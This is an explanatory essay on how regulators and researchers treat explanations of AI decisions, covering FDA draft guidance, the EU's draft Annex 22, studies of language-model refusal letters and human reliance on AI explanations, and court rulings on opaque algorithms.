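A regulator can test a model better with its own data. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), a discussion document from the French financial supervisor, recommends that auditors examine the code and data and also test the system from outside. For the outside tests, auditors assemble their own benchmark cases and build a challenger model to compare with the firm's. The firm can't tune its model to cases it has never seen. If the challenger does just as well without a sensitive input, the firm will find it harder to justify using that input.

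Sometimes a tester can't run the model and has only its past outputs. Fisher and colleagues faced this with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They built a large family of models that predicted COMPAS scores from public criminal records, and calculated how much any good model in the family could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. The method assumes that at least one of their models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. A factor that isn't dominant could also still matter a great deal to a defendant near a cut-off.

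People affected by decisions have the least access to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting them run a limited number of "what if" queries, so that someone whose file contained a mistake could see whether correcting it would reverse the decision. They argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to such queries. Companies are likely to object that the queries reveal trade secrets, and the researchers acknowledge that the cost could be considerable. Limiting the number of queries would reduce both problems.

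The organisation that must explain a decision may not have the evidence either, especially if a supplier runs the model. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log a system's inputs and outputs but not other details that shaped the result, such as the model version, prompt wording, retrieved material and thresholds.

Suppose a benefit office refuses a claim in April, its supplier replaces the model in June, and the claimant appeals in August. Rerunning her file with a different doctor's letter would show only how the new model responds. The office can still send her a fluent explanation of the April refusal, but neither the office nor a regulator can check whether it is accurate. The CJEU has already rejected complexity as an excuse, and it is unlikely to accept missing records as one.

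The office therefore needs a contract, before it makes any decisions, that gives it a record of the exact file, prompt, retrieved documents, settings and model version for every case, and the right to show these records to a regulator. The contract also needs to require the supplier to keep each old version running until the time for appeals has passed. Without the old version, the office could establish from its records what the model received in April, but not whether a different letter would have changed the result.

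## What do medicines regulators ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, often judges evidence that a model helped to produce. Its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on what companies should tell it about such models. European inspectors published a draft rule on AI in medicine factories that July. The FDA concentrates on whether a model performs well enough for its job. The European draft also asks manufacturers to record which features contributed to a model's decisions in testing, and to check that those features make sense.

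### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models whose output bears on whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. A company should:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question.
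3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the context of use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two imaginary drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in the earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk people from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that they can go home. The question is which participants don't need monitoring in hospital, and in this context of use the model's output is the only basis for the answer.

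Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants a model to examine pictures of every vial and decide whether it contains the right volume. Staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. The first is how much weight the model's output has relative to the other evidence, and the second is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

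| | Drug A: who can go home? | Drug B: are the vials properly filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | None | Measurements of a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because someone could have a life-threatening reaction away from the hospital | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The rating for Drug B depends on how likely the sample is to include an underfilled vial. Suppose that 1% of a large batch is underfilled, the model passes these vials, and staff measure 50 vials. The chance that all 50 are properly filled is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%. The sample would almost certainly reveal that a machine had underfilled half the batch, but it is a weak check on occasional errors.

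The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong and harmful decision, "and not risk intrinsic to the model". Model risk therefore does not measure how hard a model is to understand. A one-page decision tree and a neural network with millions of parameters would get the same rating if they did the same job in the Drug A trial.

### Evidence about the model

The rating determines how much the company should show. For some low-risk models, the FDA may want very little. For a high-risk model like Drug A's, it may ask for everything on a long list that includes the model's inputs, outputs, features, architecture and parameters, the reason for choosing this kind of model, and the source and quality of the training data.

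The company should also test the finished model on cases not used to build it, for example from another trial or health system. It should report the model's accuracy with confidence intervals, estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and describe its limitations, including possible biases. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

The confidence intervals matter a great deal when a reaction is rare. Suppose the model labels 300 past patients as low risk, and none of them had the reaction. If the true rate among such patients were p, the chance of seeing no reactions would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1%. Seeing no reactions is therefore compatible with a true rate of about one life-threatening reaction per hundred patients sent home.

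The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks the company to describe the methods used to build the model. It does not ask for a reason for each prediction. If a model is used to decide which participants can go home, the agency would learn how often the model wrongly sends people home, but not why it sent a particular participant home.

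If the evidence is too weak, the company can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously, collect more data, introduce safeguards or try a different kind of model. Otherwise, it has to revise or abandon the context of use. Explaining individual outputs isn't among the remedies. The guidance doesn't call for SHAP values, but the company could still submit them because the FDA will consider any evidence that supports the credibility of an output.

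The guidance does not cover AI that only makes office work more efficient, such as by drafting a submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or study results. If a language model wrote a persuasive account of why Drug A's model works, the seven steps would apply to Drug A's model but probably not to the language model.

The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. In the same month, Kelly Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The drug centre has also added guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year (Eglovitch (2026), *CDER plans new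 guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The final versions may use the term "Super Intelligence", because an executive order now has US agencies write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

### A deep-learning tool that regulators accepted

Regulators have accepted one deep-learning tool mainly on evidence of its performance. AIM-NASH, made by the American company PathAI, grades liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists normally grade the biopsies by eye and often disagree, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works.

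The developers trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the tool for use in trials in March 2025, and the FDA did so that December. The key evidence for the EMA was that the tool's readings, once verified by one pathologist, varied less than the usual consensus of three.

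This is good evidence that the tool is consistent, but weaker evidence that the grades are right, because the reference answers also came from pathologists. If most pathologists share a mistaken habit, a tool that learned it from them would agree with them and repeat the mistake every time.

But the pathologist who verifies a grade looks at the same biopsy the tool graded, and can reject the grade without knowing how the tool reached it. Nobody can check Drug A's model this way on the day a participant goes home, because any reaction would come later.

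In its general position on opaque models, the EMA asks for somewhat more explanation than the FDA does in its draft. The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (draft 2023, adopted 2024) says companies should prefer transparent models, which people can follow. They may use an opaque model if they can show that transparent ones don't perform well enough, and should then explain it with methods such as SHAP and LIME where possible. This comparison is useful because a company that has to try a simple model first may find that it does just as well.

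In January 2026, FDA (2026) announced ten principles, written with the EMA, for using AI to generate evidence at any stage of a drug's life. They include a clear context of use and performance tests that match the risk, both of which are central to the FDA's draft. JD Supra's *Model Behavior* notes that the agencies are clear that drugs must still meet the usual standards of quality, efficacy and safety. The principles are too general to settle whether a company has to explain individual outputs.

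According to EMA (2026), a shared glossary was due in the last quarter of 2026. It could prevent confusion over terms such as "validation dataset". In Europe's draft rule for factories, this means the data developers use to adjust a model while building it. The FDA avoids that use of "validation" and calls these "tuning data". An inspector who mistook results on a validation dataset for final test results would overestimate how well the model had done.

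### What Annex 22 adds

The European draft, *Annex 22*, is a new annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that medicine factories must meet. It would cover Drug B's vials but not Drug A's patients. EMA inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines regulators. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that manufacturers that export to the EU would have to follow it wherever they operate. The annex would apply to critical uses of AI, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

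Under Section 8, on explanation, the system should record during testing which features contributed to a decision, such as the rejection of a vial. Where applicable, the manufacturer should use SHAP, LIME or a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that contributed most. Before anyone approves the test results, a reviewer should check that the model uses relevant and appropriate features.

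For Drug B, the reviewer would hope the heat map highlighted the surface of the liquid. If it highlighted the label instead, the model might have learned that vials from one production line, which uses a different label, were often underfilled. The manufacturer could check this by covering the label and running the model again. Section 8 doesn't ask the manufacturer to keep recording features for every vial once the model is in use.

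Section 9 covers confidence scores, which many models give with each answer and which are meant to show how likely it is to be right. The manufacturer should log these scores during testing and set a threshold. It should also consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. Suppose Drug B's model checks 10,000 vials and gets 40 wrong. With a threshold, it leaves 300 vials undecided, including 28 of those 40, and staff measure the 300 by hand. The model then gets 12 of the remaining 9,700 wrong, so its error rate falls from 0.40% to 0.12%.

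This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model that relies on the label may be highly confident that an underfilled vial with the usual label is acceptable, and the vial would pass.

Regulators ask for these explanations in addition to strict performance tests. The test data should cover every relevant subgroup and both common and rare variations. The model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is hard to show because, according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the job now.

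### Why did the draft keep language models out?

Annex 22 covers only models that are static, meaning they don't keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Language models usually sample their tokens, so PIC/S excluded them and other generative AI from the annex, adding that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Factories could still use them for less critical work if qualified staff made sure the outputs were suitable.

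Random variation is probably the weakest reason for keeping language models out. A company can often reduce it by having the model choose the most likely token every time, and Drapeau points out that drug makers already control processes that vary, such as tests on living cells. Drapeau finds four other parts of the draft harder to apply to a language model:

- **Independent test data.** A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data that it has never seen.
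- **Recorded features.** A model can write a plausible reason for its answer, but that is only more output.
- **Confidence scores.** A high probability for a token doesn't mean that the statement is true.
- **Control over changes.** A supplier may update the model without the manufacturer's knowledge.

A manufacturer could partly solve the first problem by testing the model on internal reports written after the supplier finished training it. The third problem depends on the task. If the model writes a report on why a batch failed, the probabilities of the words are a poor guide to whether the report is right. But if it only has to choose "low", "medium" or "high" risk, the manufacturer can check whether answers with a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time, as it would for any other classifier.

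Recording which features contributed to an output is harder. The model's own explanation wouldn't be enough, and altering each test document and rerunning the model takes much more work than calculating SHAP values for a table of numbers.

Industry objected to the exclusion. In notes on a February 2026 meeting, EMA (2026) recorded about 1,300 public comments on the draft and a request to allow language models in critical uses under a "robust risk-based framework". Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, discussed the objection in a May interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). He said the drafting group had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic and instead ask how it affects patients and products and how manufacturers can reduce the risks. That change would bring the annex closer to the FDA's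 idea of model risk.

The EMA then held a workshop where experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed them in private the next day. The workshop's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. Several were about guardrails, which are controls placed around a model to prevent or catch bad outputs. The EMA wanted to know how reliably guardrails can stop invented data and wrong recommendations, how much human oversight is still necessary, and whether some critical decisions are too risky even with guardrails and oversight.

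None of the listed questions covered how a manufacturer would record the features behind a language model's decision, so the group may have to work this out without much help from the workshop. The agency had invited academics and other regulators, but the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists only speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics.

The EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending a final text of Annex 22 to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft and still excluded language models, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the exclusion may not last, but the EMA has not announced a decision.

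### What can a human reviewer catch?

Annex 22 lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the manufacturer has to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual job, and keep records of the reviews. For a critical process, the person may have to check every output.

The FDA also holds people responsible for what a model produces. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records (instructions for making a product) without adequate review. According to Drapeau, the letter had a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), an old rule that makes a factory's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications. An accurate explanation of how the AI produced the documents would not have met this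 requirement, because the quality unit still had to review them properly.

But even careful reviewers can miss a fault that affects many decisions. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a real example in the Pharmaceutical Online article. A European drug company built an AI tool that read reports of deviations (departures from normal factory procedure) and proposed a risk rating for each. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all.

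When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings across sites, they found that the tool always rated one site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and gave a low or medium rating when they were absent.

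A faithful explanation might not have exposed the fault. If it had shown that the tool rated a deviation low because the report didn't mention sterile products, a reviewer at a packaging site could easily have found that sensible. A review of features at the original factory might not have exposed the fault either, since "sterile" is a relevant word there.

Following other parts of both drafts could have revealed the problem earlier. Under Annex 22, the manufacturer should monitor whether a model's inputs still resemble those it was meant for, and reassess the model when the process changes. The FDA also wants test data that match the context of use. Bhandari's client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

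### If a model is accurate for the wrong reason

Suppose Drug A's model does very well in testing, but only because it relies on which laboratory analysed each patient's blood. The hospital with the sickest patients uses its own laboratory, so in these data the laboratory predicts risk well. At other hospitals the laboratory would not predict risk, and the model would classify some high-risk patients as safe to send home.

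If the laboratory's name is one of the inputs, a review like the one in Annex 22 would probably catch the problem, because the name should not be among the top features. The FDA would also see the name in the company's description of the model, but it might overlook one odd feature among two hundred, and the description wouldn't show how heavily the model relied on it.

However, the name may not be an input. If the laboratory's equipment gives slightly high readings, the model could identify the laboratory from the blood values alone. The attributions would then point to the blood values, as a reviewer would hope. Testing the model on patients from other hospitals would reveal the fault. The FDA suggests that test data could come from another health system or another clinical trial, but a second trial at the same hospitals would contain the same coincidence.

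| Fault in Drug A's model | Performance evidence, as in the FDA's draft | Review of features, as in Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the laboratory's name | Misses it if the test patients come from the same hospitals, unless someone notices the input | Probably catches it |
| Recognises the laboratory from blood values | Catches it if the test patients come from other hospitals | Probably misses it |
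| Uses sensible features but is often wrong | Catches it | Misses it, though the annex's performance tests would not |

A review of features can also count against a good model. If the model relied on a real but unfamiliar warning sign in the blood, the reviewer might dismiss the sign as a shortcut. Good results at several unconnected hospitals would be evidence that the sign was real, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

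Neither draft would give a trial participant a reason for being sent home. If she had the reaction that night, the company's test results would show how often the model was wrong about patients in general, but not what drove its prediction about her.

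## Does a correct explanation help people find or fix a wrong decision?

A family in the United States applies for public housing. It has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The housing agency refuses, and a language model writes a letter that correctly says the family's assets are too high and cites the right regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, but the agency refuses again because the family still owns the home.

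*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses this example, built from the real rules and a letter that the model Gemma-4-12B wrote. A separate set of rules decided the case, and the model only explained the result. The example therefore tests whether a true explanation is useful, not whether a model accurately explains its own computation.

Leaving out a reason does more harm when the agency has made a mistake. Suppose the home really belongs to the applicant's sister. If the letter mentions only the assets, the family won't know the agency has the wrong owner on file, so they can't correct the error.

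### Why one true reason may not be enough

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, while the person still asks for the same thing. (A student whom the government refuses a grant can't fix that by applying for a loan.) In symbols, let x be the application, D the rule system and Δ the cited facts that the person could change. The explanation is recourse-valid if

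D(y) = allow for some application y that differs from x only in Δ

Each independent reason for a refusal is a set of facts that is enough by itself. To reverse the decision, the applicant has to change at least one fact in every set. The housing letter cites a fact from only one of the family's two sets.

One reason can be enough if the sets overlap. Suppose a benefit excludes full-time students with savings and full-time students without children. Both exclusions apply to a childless full-time student with savings, but she can avoid both by studying part-time. A letter that gave either reason in full would mention her full-time study, and so would have recourse validity.

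An office can therefore check its rules for this problem before any model writes a letter. Arunkumar V turned seven rule systems into code: three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four that control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons would have stood if only one reason had been resolved. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

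### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar V drew 420 refusals from these systems, half of which had several reasons, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models under various instructions. The standard prompt contained the request, the rules and the decision, with instructions to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts cited in each explanation, and the code checked whether changing them could reverse the refusal. On a sample of 200, using a person's list of cited facts instead gave the same verdict 95% of the time.

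| Models | Recourse-valid explanations when several reasons applied (range) | When four or more applied (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small downloadable models | 23–70% | 12% |
| Four downloadable models with reasoning turned on | 89–99% | 76% |
| Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% | 84% |

The last column covers only 34 refusals, but the fall appears in every group. Reversing these refusals took 4.5 changes on average, so a short letter can easily leave one out. American credit law may add to the difficulty. Arunkumar V notes that the guidance on Regulation B advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Someone refused for five independent reasons could be told four of them, fix all four and still not get the loan.

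Arunkumar V tested whether checking that an explanation named a real reason would have caught these failures. The test used the AUROC, the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. The check scored 0.93 for the small models when only one reason applied, but 0.49 across all 20 models when several did. Of the explanations that stated at least one real reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused again after she fixed everything they cited.

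An office might also give a model the file and the outcome but not the rules. Without the rules, the score of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest downloadable model in the study, fell from 97% to 58% when several reasons applied, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Among ten smaller models, the change ranged from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 29, but all ten named the reasons in the rules less often. A score can rise because a model that doesn't know which facts matter may list many and include the right ones by luck.

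### Which fixes worked?

The simplest fix was to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 points for the 14 downloadable models that had started below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The small models' explanations cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for 10 of the 11 small models a larger share of those facts was irrelevant.

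Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference. The CJEU suggested this kind of counterfactual for CK, but here the models wrote it without rerunning the case. When Arunkumar V applied the proposed changes exactly as written, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval.

The same three models did best, averaging 95%, when the rule system computed every reason and the models only put the reasons into words. An office that decides by written rules can do this with little effort, but one whose language model makes the decision has to rerun the file through the model instead to test possible changes.

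Some applicants can't reverse a refusal because it rests on facts they can't change, such as their age, a past conviction or, in some cases, their citizenship. When Arunkumar V held such facts fixed, the share of refusals with several reasons that became impossible to reverse was 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not the rates among real applicants. A useful letter would advise these people not to spend money trying to reverse the decision, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations included this advice.

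### Can another model find the missing reasons?

A large agency can't have a person check every letter for missing reasons, so it may want a language model to do it. How well that works depends on what the agency asks the model. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would succeed, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An agency would therefore have to test its chosen model on cases with known answers.

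Judges did much worse in a study where the models made the decisions themselves. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models apply written rules to policies, contracts, government regulations and basketball transactions. In one example, two models correctly reject a claim. One rejects it because of a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. Someone who checked only the answers would miss the first model's error.

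On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 15 language models and three specialised scoring models could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. The best scored 0.57, even though the language models were told what a complete justification needed. Llama 3.1 70B identified only about a tenth of the incomplete ones.

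If a model finds one sufficient ground for rejection and stops there, its argument is valid, but Zhao and colleagues may still count it as incomplete. This standard is too strict if the only question is whether the decision was right. It makes more sense for a claimant, who needs to know about the other grounds before she appeals.

Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the share of incomplete justifications by only 1 or 2 points, whereas a similar instruction had greatly improved the refusal letters. This may be because a letter gains recourse validity by mentioning enough facts, while for a justification in RGDT-Bench the model must also judge each condition correctly and support it with the right rule and evidence. Training a model specifically to recognise incomplete justifications raised the score to 0.69, but the model still caught only a third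 of them.

### Do some groups get worse explanations?

An office could give everyone a true reason for its decision but give some people more useful explanations than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* compares explanations for imaginary people who differ only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name. The study used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each prompt stated the decision, so the models only had to explain it. Five models explained the decision in both versions of each scenario, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

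The explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words and two school grades in reading level. Differences on all eight measures were statistically significant, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.86, conventionally considered small to large. However, this is weak evidence of bias, because the test did not account for which person got the longer explanation. If a man gets 100 words and a woman 130 in one scenario, and the reverse in the next, the average difference is 30 words but neither sex is at a disadvantage. Any change of name can also alter a model's wording a little, and the study describes no control in which one name replaced another from the same group.

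The comparisons that recorded the direction of each difference are more informative. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but that result comes from only eight scenarios. The average difference in length between explanations for racial minorities and those for white people was only two words. Of 25 such comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance.

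The choice of model mattered more. The average gap in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and under 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other, which is a serious fault no matter who gets the shorter explanation. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or reading level in the two models tested.

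This study did not test whether the shorter explanations were less useful. When several reasons apply, a letter that makes fewer points is more likely to leave one out. An office could test this by swapping names in its own files and comparing recourse validity (how often following the explanation's advice would change the decision) between groups. Swapping names within each group would show how much the results vary by chance.

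### Do explanations help officials reject wrong outputs?

An official who reviews a model's recommendation may be able to correct it before the decision letter goes out. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how well people with relevant experience do this. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers set how many suggestions were wrong.

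The chatbot's suggestions raised caseworkers' overall accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion, showing it cut accuracy from 38% to about 20%. On the easy questions, of which there were only four, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

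All the suggestions came with reasons, and the researchers had picked the most plausible wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows how much harm wrong advice with reasons can do, but not whether the reasons added to the harm. To test that, researchers have to show some people the same advice without the reasons.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults used an AI that was right half the time to help them answer factual questions. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. The researchers generated the AI's explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, even when it was wrong. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

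*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in another experiment. Participants rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a much better result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

| Experiment | Accepted correct advice, without → with explanation | Rejected wrong advice, without → with explanation |
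|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

(In the last row, people had to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.)

An agency that measures only overall accuracy could conclude that explanations help even if they lead people to catch fewer wrong decisions. Suppose Nevada's tool writes 1,000 rulings and 900 are correct, as its contract requires. If referees behaved like the people in the factual quiz, explanations would raise the number of correct final rulings from about 627 to 721, because referees would overrule the tool less often when it was right. But they would catch only 17 of the 100 wrong rulings instead of 22. Real referees would surely overrule fewer correct rulings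 than this, but explanations could still have both effects on a smaller scale.

The logic questions probably turned out differently because the page contained everything a reader needed to check the argument. Someone who doesn't know Brazil's population can't identify a false figure by reasoning alone. Even so, people who saw explanations of the logic questions left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The groups were also small, with only 20 people in each.

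Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, where a written explanation is hard to match to the picture. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, they became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%. In a separate comparison, people corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations and 38% when they saw the probability the AI gave each answer. With 20 people in each group, that difference was not statistically significant.

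A benefit referee is in a better position than the people in the factual quiz, because the referee can consult the transcript and the law. But checking the stated reason won't reveal one that was left out. An official who reviews the housing letter can confirm that the family's assets exceed the limit, but has no reason to ask who owns the home.

### What helped reviewers more?

Links to sources helped more than explanations in the factual quiz. Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. When the AI gave both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who did not, although people who open links may be more careful anyway.

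People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave population figures that worked out at about half. An agency that asks a model to polish its explanations could therefore remove one of the few signs of an error that reviewers notice.

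Another approach is to warn reviewers that a model may be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they worked alone. But the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations across groups, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally compared with showing the recommendations alone.

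The researchers generated the bias figures in the charts at random, so the charts did not describe a real model. Because the figures contained no information about which recommendations to distrust, any benefit must have come from prompting people to think about bias.

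## What should happen to an output that nobody can explain?

Suppose a benefit office's model recommends refusing a claim, and nobody can find out why. Testers change the facts in the file one at a time, but the recommendation stays the same, and the supplier can't explain it either. The law could forbid offices from using such a model. A less strict law could require the office to withhold the recommendation, require an official to decide the claim afresh, allow a court to annul the refusal later, or accept the recommendation because the model has done well in tests. Real rules exist for each of these responses.

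### Forbidding the system

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let public authorities decide more individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that decides whether French laws are constitutional. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so an authority might not know which rules had produced a decision.

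The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but set limits. An authority must understand its algorithm, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how it applied the algorithm to their case. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, on one whose workings it has to keep secret (for example, for national defence), or on one that processes sensitive data such as health records.

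Read literally, the ban on self-revising algorithms doesn't cover language models in ordinary use, because their parameters stay fixed until the supplier releases a new version, which the authority could test and approve. But the court's reason for the ban also applies to them, since an authority can't explain in detail how a language model reached a refusal. The court also said that permitted algorithms apply rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and nobody defines these for a language model. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contained almost the same words about explaining decisions. Its sponsors wanted to stop authorities from automating decisions with algorithms they can't explain, such as deep learning.

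In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each EU country. The unit compares the data with watch lists and "pre-determined" criteria to find people whom nobody yet suspects of terrorism or serious crime. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

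The CJEU was also worried about opacity. If nobody can tell why a program picked out a passenger, the official who has to review the match has nothing to check, and the passenger may be unable to argue in court that it was discriminatory. This concern also applies to models the ban doesn't cover, because a model that stops learning before anyone uses it can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. Freezing a model might therefore satisfy the word "pre-determined" without helping the passenger.

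A ban can also harm claimants. If officials wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims and an opaque model wrongly refuses 5%, banning the model denies benefits to three more of every hundred people with valid claims. Some of them could use the officials' reasons to win an appeal, but probably not all.

### Withholding the output

The passenger ruling also covers individual outputs. Whenever the system finds a match, an official must review it before the unit sends it to the police or another authority. The CJEU held that the unit must not send the match on if the official finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if the unit has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.

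This works because doing nothing is an acceptable result for the passenger. But if a benefit office withholds its model's recommendation, the claimant still has no money and somebody still has to decide her claim. Similarly, after an "undecided" result under the EU's draft Annex 22, staff still have to measure the vial by hand. In the FDA's Drug A example, ignoring an output could be dangerous. If the model rated a participant as high-risk and nobody could see why, the doctors should still keep her in hospital, since an unnecessary night there does less harm than a life-threatening reaction at home.

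A benefit office could apply the same idea by letting an opaque model approve claims but never refuse them. Wrong approvals would cost the office money, but nobody would receive an unexplained refusal. The arrangement could still be unfair. If the model immediately approved 70% of citizens' claims but only 50% of equally good claims from foreign residents, the foreign residents would wait longer on average. Officials might also be more suspicious of the claims they reviewed, because they would know the model had not approved them.

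### Having a person decide afresh

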